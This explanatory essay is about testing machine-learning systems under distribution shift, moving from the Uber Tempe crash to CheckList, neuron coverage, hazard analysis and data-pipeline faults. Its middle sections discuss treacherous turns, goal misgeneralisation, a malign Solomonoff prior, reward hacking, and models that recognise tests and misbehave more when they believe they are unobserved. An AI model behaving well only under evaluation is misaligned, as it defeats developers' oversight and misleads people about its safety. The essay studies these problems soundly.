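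An unfamiliar input may have started the sequence that led to the pedestrian's death, but several other faults also had to occur. Better data would not have removed the block on braking, switched on Volvo's emergency braking system or made the operator watch the road. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors.

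The classifier's error rate would also have been a poor measure of the danger, because the harm depended on how the rest of the system handled each error. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In a simulation of the crash, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. But it also recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so the simulation doesn't show how much the tracking change alone would have helped.

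Counting crashes of the whole car would have included all of these interactions, but severe crashes are too rare to give a useful estimate of their rate. Uber recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. By the 3/n rule, even 50,000 trips without a death would have shown only that the rate of deaths was probably below about one in 17,000 trips.

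## Whether distribution shift explains misaligned behaviour

Some AI safety researchers see distribution shift as a large part of why a capable AI system that behaved well in training might later do serious harm. They are mainly concerned with misaligned behaviour, in which a system competently does something its developers did not intend.

### Missed in training, or unlike training

*My understanding of the alignment problem*, a forum post by the researcher Daniel Dewey, describes evaluation breakdown as one of two ways that training could produce systematically harmful models. As a model's behaviour becomes more sophisticated, the people or programs that score it may no longer fully understand it. The model can then get good scores by making bad outcomes look good, and training reinforces this.

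The other is high-level distribution shift, in which some broad feature of the model's situation changes but the basic workings of the world stay the same, so the model's skills still work. For example, a model trained to increase a company's profits might continue to do so during a national emergency, when it should stop. Fog on a road sign is a different kind of shift because it makes a classifier less competent.

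Dewey thinks deployed models will usually misbehave either because they behaved the same way in training and nobody noticed, or because nobody trained them on similar enough situations. He allows that less standard training methods could fail in other ways.

Benjamin Plaut makes a similar argument in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*. Developers presumably wouldn't deploy a system that had done bad things in training, so if it does bad things later, the likely cause is some difference between training and use. Plaut lists exceptions, including failures too rare to appear in training, failures developers knew about and accepted, and harm from several agents that are each safe alone. He also cites the Tempe crash as an example of misgeneralisation, although some of its causes, such as the block on braking, had nothing to do with unfamiliar inputs.

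Plaut applies the idea to systems that behave well only under human supervision, treating the end of supervision as a distribution shift. He prefers to judge alignment by behaviour, so a system that behaves well under supervision is aligned in that situation, but its good behaviour may not continue when supervision ends. People often say that such a system has the wrong "true goal", which nobody can observe directly and which Plaut doubts is always a coherent concept. He offers his account as a complement to talk of goals, with the advantage that researchers can test it by experiment.

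### Ngo's objections and Dewey's replies

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to Dewey's second category in the comments on the post. He argued that the system's growing abilities may cause the shift. A model could stay in the same environment but become intelligent enough for a "treacherous turn", in which it behaves well until bad behaviour would succeed. Similarly, humans were still in their ancestral environment when they developed the skills and goals that make them dangerous to other species, and they then changed that environment themselves.

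Dewey replied that both cases fit his categories. If further training gives a model new harmful behaviours, either its trainers can't recognise them as harmful, or the behaviours occur in situations that come up in use but not in training. An earlier version's good behaviour doesn't guarantee that the current version will behave well. In the human case, he thinks the distribution clearly shifted, even though humans shifted it. Someone who wanted harmless humans could have checked their behaviour in other circumstances first, or kept them in a sandbox where circumstances stayed the same.

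This reply shows that a shift occurred, which Ngo didn't deny. He objected that the shift is an uninteresting description of what goes wrong. He compared it to saying that humans are dangerous because some now live in different places from their ancestors, when the danger comes from human cognition, though he admitted that the analogy was unfair. The choice of description matters mainly for what researchers do next. Dewey's description suggests testing models in more situations or controlling where they operate, while Ngo's suggests studying how they think.

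Ngo also objected that everything in the real world shifts all the time, so the concept doesn't narrow anything down. Dewey's definition narrows it a little, because a high-level shift has to leave the model's skills intact. But a change of government or a new product could also leave them intact, and most such changes presumably cause no disaster. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found only weak evidence of systems learning the wrong goals, even though distribution shift is very common. Shift may be necessary for many of these failures, but it is little help in predicting when they will happen.

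Ngo's last objection was that the claim may be true by definition. If an agent caused no catastrophes in training, then any catastrophe it causes later must come from a different situation. The exchange ends without a reply from Dewey.

The objection is strong if the only evidence of a shift is the harm itself. Treating low accuracy as proof that test data are out-of-distribution has the same flaw. But new harm need not always count as a shift, since some failures, like those in the work on low probability estimation, are too rare to appear in training. The shift view becomes informative when someone can name the relevant difference in advance, such as Plaut's change from supervised to unsupervised operation.

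### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) studies failures in which a system in a new setting keeps the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal, but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. The paper counts a system as capable of a task if developers could tune it to do the task well in little time compared with training it from scratch. It defines a goal as a task that the system's behaviour already accomplishes, so the definition doesn't require any inner desire. The feedback in training must also have been correct, which separates this failure from evaluation breakdown.

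In one experiment, an agent moved around a small simulated grid and got a reward for each tree it chopped down. Trees grew back faster when more were left, so the best strategy was to chop fewer when they were scarce. The agent learned continuously in 256 copies of this world, and the researchers never reset them.

At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. Its reward rose as it got better at chopping, but then it cut down the last trees in most of the worlds and got almost no reward for a long time. Eventually it learned to chop very little when six or fewer trees were left, and the trees and the reward recovered. In other runs, where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut them all down.

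Until its reward peaked, the agent had been so bad at chopping that improving always increased its reward. Its experience was therefore consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". The agent's own skill caused the shift in the number of trees, much as a prediction can change the data in performative prediction. Ngo's first objection describes this case well. Dewey's reply also applies, because the agent had little experience of scarce trees when it started to destroy them.

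*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows how distribution shift can turn a small loss of reward into a large one. Suppose a simulated mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to that corner gets 0.99 on average, and one that looks for the cheese gets 1. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible reward could produce either. If the cheese is somewhere else in 90% of later mazes, the corner-seeking mouse's average falls to 0.1.

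The researchers prove a general version of this. If the share of training situations that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the training tolerance, some acceptable policy pursues the wrong goal, and it can do badly after the shift. In the example, the shift makes the loss 90 times as large, but it doesn't explain why training produced a mouse that seeks the corner. As with underspecification, that depends on random choices and on which solutions the training method favours. *Distribution shifts and the importance of AI safety* describes a shift as revealing an alignment failure, which fits this case better than saying that the shift causes the failure.

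The size of a shift is also a poor predictor of the harm it causes. Shah and colleagues describe another agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned the agent's view upside down, which changed nearly everything it saw, it got stuck. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed the partner competently and was penalised repeatedly, which was worse than getting stuck.

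This causes trouble for safeguards meant to detect shifts. Plaut and his collaborators used CoinRun, a video game other researchers had designed as a benchmark. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem, had used the same game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent went past it to the right-hand wall.

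The researchers then let the agent hand control to a mentor when a detector classified the situation as unfamiliar. Several established detectors did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. With one of the two best methods, the agent asked for help with a fixed probability at each step, regardless of the input, so it was more likely to ask when a level took a long time. Plaut notes that this works only because walking to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun.

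More varied training has worked better. Shah and colleagues found that it prevented the failure in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had an adversary choose the training mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. They prove that an agent trained nearly perfectly this way does nearly as well as possible under any mix of those mazes. Current methods for this kind of training came closer to that result than ordinary training did. Thinking about shift is useful here because it suggests a remedy, but the remedy requires simulated situations in which the intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour, and correct rewards in those situations.

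These experiments give little evidence of how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to produce it. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) also trained a language model on deliberately biased questions, and the model learned to choose answers by their position.

### The argument from Solomonoff induction

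*Distributional Shifts*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, argues that the danger would remain even for a learning method that does not require independent draws from one fixed distribution. Its example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for predicting a sequence of symbols.

The method considers every computer program and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a post on the same forum, defines the probability of a sequence as the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict the next symbol, the method compares the weights of the programs that have matched the sequence so far. No real computer could run the full method.

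In return, the method has a guaranteed limit on its errors. Suppose the symbols are 0s and 1s and some program of 1,000 bits prints the true sequence. The method then gives that sequence a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. This probability is the product of the probabilities it gave to each correct symbol in turn. Whenever it gives the correct symbol a probability of one half or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long the sequence is and however much its pattern changes.

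But the guarantee limits only the number of errors. A harmful program could make the same predictions as a harmless one a million times, then differ once, when a wrong answer would be disastrous. Nobody could tell the two apart from the earlier observations, and a single error is well within the limit of 1,000. This is a treacherous turn by a hypothesis inside the learning method. The wiki entry concludes that distribution shift is not technically involved, but that training and use still differ in an important way, because wrong answers have consequences only in use.

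One objection is that a program needs extra instructions to predict well at first and mislead later. If these took 30 bits, the harmful program would have only about a billionth of the harmless one's weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* replies that a short program could do this without those instructions by simulating a whole world, where agents that evolved might choose to behave this way. Whether such programs would have much weight is speculative, and the post's figures are rough guesses. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a former sceptic comes to accept the idea only in part.

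The argument is about an idealised method, so it is not evidence of how often neural networks behave this way. But it does show that limiting the number of errors under every possible shift would not rule out a disaster. Dewey could still call the moment when errors start to matter a high-level shift, and the wiki entry itself describes "distributional shift" as an apt metaphor. Even so, developers would have trouble testing for such a shift. According to *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the central difficulty is that nobody can safely test how a system behaves when it really could cause a catastrophe, because the test would create the danger.

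### Models that can recognise a test

A system can behave differently in tests only if something distinguishes tests from real use, and for current language models something often does. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a detector to classify conversations. It labelled nearly all conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of those from real use.

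A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily do so unprompted, or act differently when it does. But there is some evidence that recognition can affect behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, and adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model might instead behave worse in a test because its actions there have no real consequences.

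Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1% of conversations that it takes for tests and 2% of all others. If it takes 99% of test conversations and 5% of real ones for tests, the two rates are

measured in testing: 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 2% ≈ 0.12%

in real use: 0.05 × 0.1% + 0.95 × 2% ≈ 1.9%.

The true rate is 16 times the measured rate of 0.12%. A larger test would only narrow the confidence interval around the measured rate. Importance weighting would hardly help either, because so few of the test inputs resemble real use.

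The bias arises because the model takes 99% of one kind of conversation for tests but only 5% of the other. If it took 30% of both kinds for tests, its rate of misbehaviour would be about 1.4% in each. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, makes this point about tasks that look suspicious in themselves. If such tasks occur in both testing and use, they should raise the same suspicion in both, and the test can still represent real use.

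Developers can look for models that remark on being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares such remarks in tests and real use, but warns that their absence doesn't show that a model is unaware of being tested. Williams and colleagues instead try to remove the difference between tests and real use. They take real conversations with an earlier model, delete the last reply and have the new model write its own. The resulting conversations looked like tests about as rarely as real ones did.

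Researchers used this method to predict how often GPT-5 models would misbehave after release. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. Those prompts also came from real conversations, which OpenAI had picked because earlier models misbehaved in them, so recognition may not explain the difference. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming no change.

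Its worst prediction for that model was that a behaviour would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, when the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as the tools available to the model, and found that changes in what users asked mattered less. They still consider traditional tests crucial for rare, severe failures, because an ordinary sample of conversations contains few situations where those failures could happen.

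## Testing without a reference distribution

Testers often write their own cases to look for rare, severe failures. Software engineers have done this for decades, and Rostamzadeh and colleagues drew on that practice when recommending tests for corner cases. Such tests need no reference distribution, because the tester picks a behaviour the system should have, checks it on suitable inputs and looks into any failure, whether or not those inputs are common.

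### Behavioural tests

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method for testing language-processing models purely by their behaviour, without looking at how they work inside. Testers start from a list of abilities that the task requires, such as handling negation, names or the order of events. For each ability they write up to three types of test:

- In a minimum functionality test, the tester writes simple examples with known answers.
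- In an invariance test, the tester changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another.
- In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a message, for instance, should not make a model rate it more positively.

One minimum functionality test checked whether Google's commercial sentiment model, which rates text as positive, negative or neutral, could handle negation. The researchers wrote the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" and a list of words for each gap. Two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service") give 12 sentences, all of which should be rated negative. In late 2019, the model got 76.4% of such sentences wrong. It also failed 20.8% of the invariance tests that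 swapped place names and 34.6% of the directional tests that added an insult.

A model can do well on sampled data and still have failures like these. Ribeiro and colleagues tested the research models BERT and RoBERTa after further training on film reviews. On held-out reviews that contained a negation, BERT was right 91.5% of the time and RoBERTa 93.9%. On sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%.

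BERT's two results are compatible. If BERT fails just as often on real sentences of this form, such sentences can make up at most about 10% of the reviews with negation, because 10% × 84.8% accounts for its 8.5% error on those reviews. The designed test identifies the problem, and the sampled test limits how common it can be in film reviews. Some of the failures on the designed test may also occur because its sentences are about airlines instead of films.

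The 84.8% is a failure rate on sentences generated from a template, so it does not measure how often BERT will fail in use. If a company knew that one in 200 customer messages had this form, it could estimate that such messages add about 0.4 percentage points to the error rate. Without knowing how common they are, it could conclude only that the fault exists.

Passing a test proves less than failing one. The commercial sentiment models passed a fairness check by always rating sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this doesn't show the models are fair, only that they aren't unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

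*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compares sampled and designed tests of small classifiers that filter the inputs to language models. One classifier had a combined score above 0.98 on held-out data but wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts chosen to be difficult. Extra training on designed examples mainly fixed cases similar to those examples.

### Does a checklist help people find bugs?

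Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 people with experience in language processing two hours to test a BERT model that judges whether two questions ask the same thing. A third got no help, a third got the list of abilities, and a third got the list and the tools for writing templates. The table gives averages per person. A "bug" is a test whose failures the participant rated as worth fixing, which meant at least 3 out of 5.

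| | No help | List of abilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The list accounts for most of the improvement. It more than doubled the number of bugs found, while the templates multiplied the number of examples by 40 but added less than one bug per person. With six people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance. Two tests may also have exposed the same underlying fault, so the bug counts may exceed the number of distinct faults.

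The method also helped experts. The Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment model already had its own test sets, including one for negation, and regularly added examples from customers' complaints. In a session of about five hours, the team thought of roughly 30 tests, ran about 20 and found many bugs it had not known about. This is evidence that a mature testing process can miss basic faults, although no comparison team spent the same five hours another way.

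### Metamorphic tests

Invariance and directional tests come from metamorphic testing, a technique for programs whose correct outputs are unknown. An engineer may not know the sine of 37° but knows it must equal the sine of 143°. If a program gives different values for the two, it has a fault.

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two systems that apply this idea to self-driving cars. DeepTest makes geometric changes to road photographs and checks the model's steering angle. DeepRoad uses an image-generating network to add rain or snow to a scene. In both, the tester only needs to know how the change should affect the steering, and often it should have no effect.

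A metamorphic test can give a lower bound on an error rate without labels. For example, whether two questions ask the same thing doesn't depend on their order, so if a model answers "yes" in one order and "no" in the other, one answer must be wrong. The error rate, averaged over both orders, is therefore at least half the rate at which the answers differ.

When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped the order of the two questions in each pair, BERT changed its answer 4.4% of the time. One of the two answers must be wrong whenever they differ, so its error rate on those pairs was at least 2.2%. Its error rate on the ordinary labelled test was 8.9%, and the check therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the errors, probably because the model usually gives the same wrong answer in both orders. The check cannot detect such errors, so a model that always answered "yes" would pass it.

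The tester can also be wrong about the relation. On a given road, a car should steer at nearly the same angle in snow, but it should slow down. A test that expects all of the car's actions to stay the same would count correctly slowing down as a failure.

### Neuron coverage

Neither behavioural nor metamorphic tests tell testers which parts of a system they have missed. For ordinary programs, engineers often measure code coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during testing. A neural network runs almost the same lines for every input, so this measure is of little use. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, and its output is a number, which testers rescale to between 0 and 1 within each layer. For a chosen threshold t,

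neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one test input ÷ all neurons.

Coverage depends heavily on t. For one image classifier that Harel-Canada and colleagues studied, coverage on unaltered test images was 95% with t = 0 and 1.3% with t = 0.75. This may be why published figures disagree so much. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached nearly 100% coverage, while DeepXplore reports between 57.7% and 83.6% for three networks on all 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The 2019 paper also reports that testers can still find corner cases after reaching 100% coverage.

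To test whether raising coverage exposes more faults, Harel-Canada and colleagues altered sets of 100 images with algorithms that search for small changes that make a network fail. They modified the search to also reward activity in more neurons, and varied the weight of that reward. They produced 2,095 test sets across eight networks and calculated 64 correlations between coverage and the share of images that caused errors. Only two were strong and positive, and 33 were negative. Test sets with higher coverage also tended to contain less natural images.

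Part of this result follows from the design. The search optimized for both errors and coverage, and its success at causing errors fell from 65% to 35% as the weight on coverage rose from zero to its maximum. The experiment is good evidence against using coverage as a target when generating tests, but weaker evidence about whether, among test sets that people collect in the ordinary way, those with higher coverage find more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found a lack of correlation, and they do not call coverage useless.

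*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier results in favour of coverage credited it with finding faults that were more likely found by the search for adversarial inputs used to produce the tests.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, question the assumption that test sets with higher coverage should find more faults. A test set made up only of strange cases may find many faults and still leave most of the system's normal behaviour untested. They also argue that adding a test should never lower coverage. A newer measure, based on the variance of neurons' outputs, breaks this rule. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's inventors proposed counting only the tests that raise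 the score. The score then depends on the order of the tests, and when Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images, it varied by up to 10.4%.

### Hazard analysis

Hazard analysis starts with a harm and works back to the conditions that could cause it. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, use an automatic braking system as their example. One chain runs as follows:

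1. The car hits a child who is crossing the road.
2. The car did not brake.
3. The detector was not confident enough that it had seen a pedestrian.
4. The child looked small in the camera image.
5. The training images included too few small pedestrians.

Each step suggests a test and a possible remedy. Developers could add images of children, lower the detector confidence required to trigger braking, or specify the distance at which the detector must recognise a child. The analysis can also cover parts of the system unrelated to a classifier's errors, such as the one-second block on braking in the Tempe crash.

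Bennaceur and colleagues combine this with requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system must do and under what conditions. Their framework, REAL, starts with a requirement, such as avoiding pedestrians, and rules that describe possible scenarios. A search program combines people, weather and movements according to these rules and runs the scenarios in a driving simulator. Developers discard failures in scenarios the system was never meant to handle, group the rest by cause and decide whether to change the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirement.

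The original detector consistently failed to recognise children with enough confidence to make the car brake. The researchers then compared several changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Larger detection model | Detection score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 examples of children | Collisions in the scenarios that had failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather |
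| Further training on 50 examples of failures | Almost no improvement |
| Gentle braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% |

The 8% comes from two collisions in 25 runs, so its 95% Wilson interval is about 2% to 25%. Even a precise figure would apply only to the scenarios the researchers chose. They attribute the larger model's late braking to its slower response, but the model took only 1.6 milliseconds longer per image. A car at 45 mph travels about 3 centimetres in that time, so there may have been another cause.

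The study shows how a harm can lead developers to a specific weakness and a repair, but it didn't compare REAL with another process, so it can't show that REAL works better. No outside engineers or road users took part. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim to find every failure. For example, the tests would include a dog running into the road only after someone had added dogs to the rules.

### Operational testing and debug testing

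Besides designed tests, software engineering has a second tradition that starts from the operational profile, the distribution of demands that a system is expected to meet in use. This profile plays the same role as a reference distribution. Strigini and Pizza (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, call this approach operational testing, in which engineers choose cases according to how likely they are in use. Their term for designed tests is debug testing, in which engineers look for cases that seem likely to cause a failure or that satisfy a coverage criterion.

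Engineers disagreed about whether to use debug testing or operational testing. Those using the Cleanroom development method generally did no debug testing, and the testing expert Boris Beizer attacked the method for creating false confidence. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) write in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that only a small minority of industrial organisations relied on operational testing, and that neither side had much evidence.

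Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, studied a common form of debug testing, in which engineers divide inputs into groups and test a few from each. Earlier theoretical work had found, surprisingly, that this was hardly better than choosing inputs at random. Hamlet and Taylor attributed this to groups containing both inputs that work and inputs that fail, since a tester can easily pick one that works. The method does much better when a group is narrow and matches a real weakness, such as code the programmer was already worried about.

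They conclude that engineers can gain confidence in a program's daily performance only from tests that mimic daily use. But they make an exception for catastrophic failures, which may be so rare that operational testing finds them too late. They think engineers can look for these only with designed tests. Rostamzadeh and colleagues can therefore cite software engineering in support of designed tests, but the field had not stopped using distributions.

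### Which approach gives the more reliable program?

Frankl and colleagues, who include Littlewood and Strigini, compared the two approaches by how often the program would fail after engineers had repaired every fault that the tests exposed. Suppose that a fault causes a failure in a share q of uses, and that each test has a probability d of exposing it. In a simple version of their model, the expected failure rate after n tests is

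Σ q · (1 − d)ⁿ,

where the sum runs over all the faults. In operational testing, d equals q, so the tests tend to expose the most frequent failures first. In debug testing, d depends on the tester's judgement.

In an invented example, fault A makes a program fail once in 100 uses and fault B once in 10,000. Before testing, the program fails 10,100 times per million uses. The table shows the expected failure rate after 500 tests.

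| Testing method | Chance that a test exposes A | Chance that a test exposes B | Failures per million uses afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 1% | 0.01% | 161 |
| Debug, aimed at B | 0.1% | 5% | 6,064 |
| Debug, aimed at both | 2% | 2% | 0.4 |

The tester who aims at B is almost certain to find a failure but leaves the program far less reliable than operational testing would. One of Frankl and colleagues' main points is that a method can be good at finding failures without being good at improving reliability. The tester who aims at both faults does much better than either. Debug testing gives the more reliable program when testers' suspicions match the faults that matter in use. Operational testing gives the better result when those suspicions are wrong and the operational profile is right. Before release, a debug tester can't easily tell which situation applies.

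Frankl and colleagues judged faults by how often they cause failures and ignored how much harm those failures do, although they noted that the same analysis could be applied to each level of severity. If each failure from B did 1,000 times as much harm as one from A, operational testing would leave about 95,000 units of harm per million uses, compared with about 6,000 for debug testing aimed at B. A shift can also reverse the ranking. If inputs that trigger B became 100 times as common after testing, the operationally tested program would fail about 9,600 times per million uses, compared with 6,064 times for the program tested for B.

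The model assumes that a repair removes a fault and creates no new ones. That assumption is doubtful even for ordinary programs, and more so for learned models, because retraining can change their answers to many inputs at once. When Bennaceur and colleagues changed their detector's design and confidence thresholds, it missed fewer children, but the car braked more often when it didn't need to. Developers of learned models therefore have more reason to repeat a sampled test after each repair.

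The approaches also differ in what a pass means. If a system passes n tests drawn from its operational profile, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on its failure rate under that profile. No such rule applies to designed tests, which cover only the failures their designers imagined. Hamlet and Taylor point out that once engineers have fixed every fault a set of designed tests was meant to find, passing those tests provides little evidence about other faults. Bertolino and Strigini, in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, add that testing can prove the absence of faults only if it tries every possible input.

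### Recreating faults in a data pipeline

Some recent work combines designed faults with averages over a distribution. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studies faults in data pipelines, the programs that collect and combine records into a model's inputs. Its main example is a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. One program matches each subscriber to their listening history. If the match fails, the pipeline enters zero, and an active listener looks like someone who has stopped using the service.

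The model's inputs would look the same if people really had stopped listening, but many more of them would then leave. As with the clinic's coughing patients, unlabelled inputs alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. The pipeline's own logs often can, because they may record whether each match succeeded. Leest and colleagues use this extra information in four steps:

1. Find out from the logs which operations have changed and how often they fail.
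2. Recreate those faults in old records for which the outcome is known.
3. Reweight the old records to resemble the current subscribers, using only data that the faults have not affected.
4. Run the model on the altered records and compare its answers with the known outcomes.

The test is counterfactual because it estimates how the model would have done on the old records if they had passed through today's pipeline. Engineers can also repeat it with one fault removed, to estimate what a repair would be worth:

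repair gain = score for current users with the fault repaired − score for current users with the fault.

Leest and colleagues first showed why the cause of a shift matters. They estimated the F1 score of a model that predicts which subscribers will leave. F1 combines the share of departing subscribers the model finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. The table gives the average error of each estimate, in points out of 100. Optimal transport here means pairing new records with old ones and assuming that the outcomes stayed the same.

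| What changed | Assuming no change in the score | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| Matching failed for half of the records | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Importance weighting worked when the population had changed, and optimal transport worked when the pipeline had changed. When both had changed, each method did worse than assuming the score had stayed the same. In further tests on the same service, with missing data and a changing population, the new method was off by 6.8 points on average, compared with 9.9 for importance weighting and 15.7 for optimal transport. It was usually the most accurate method on the other datasets too, though not for every score.

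In a simulated 12-week case with five faults, the size of a fault was a poor guide to how much repairing it would help. In week 6, matching to customer profiles failed for a large share of subscribers, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting a change in how the pipeline recorded payment methods would have helped more. In week 12, restoring up-to-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have found fewer of the subscribers who were about to leave.

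Leest and colleagues created all of these faults themselves and, in the main experiments, assumed that engineers had identified every one. When four faults occurred at once and the method was given information about only some of them, its estimates were less accurate. It also missed a sharp fall in the model's score in week 8 of the simulated case. The score fell even without the artificial faults, at the same time as the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled, but they could not establish the cause.
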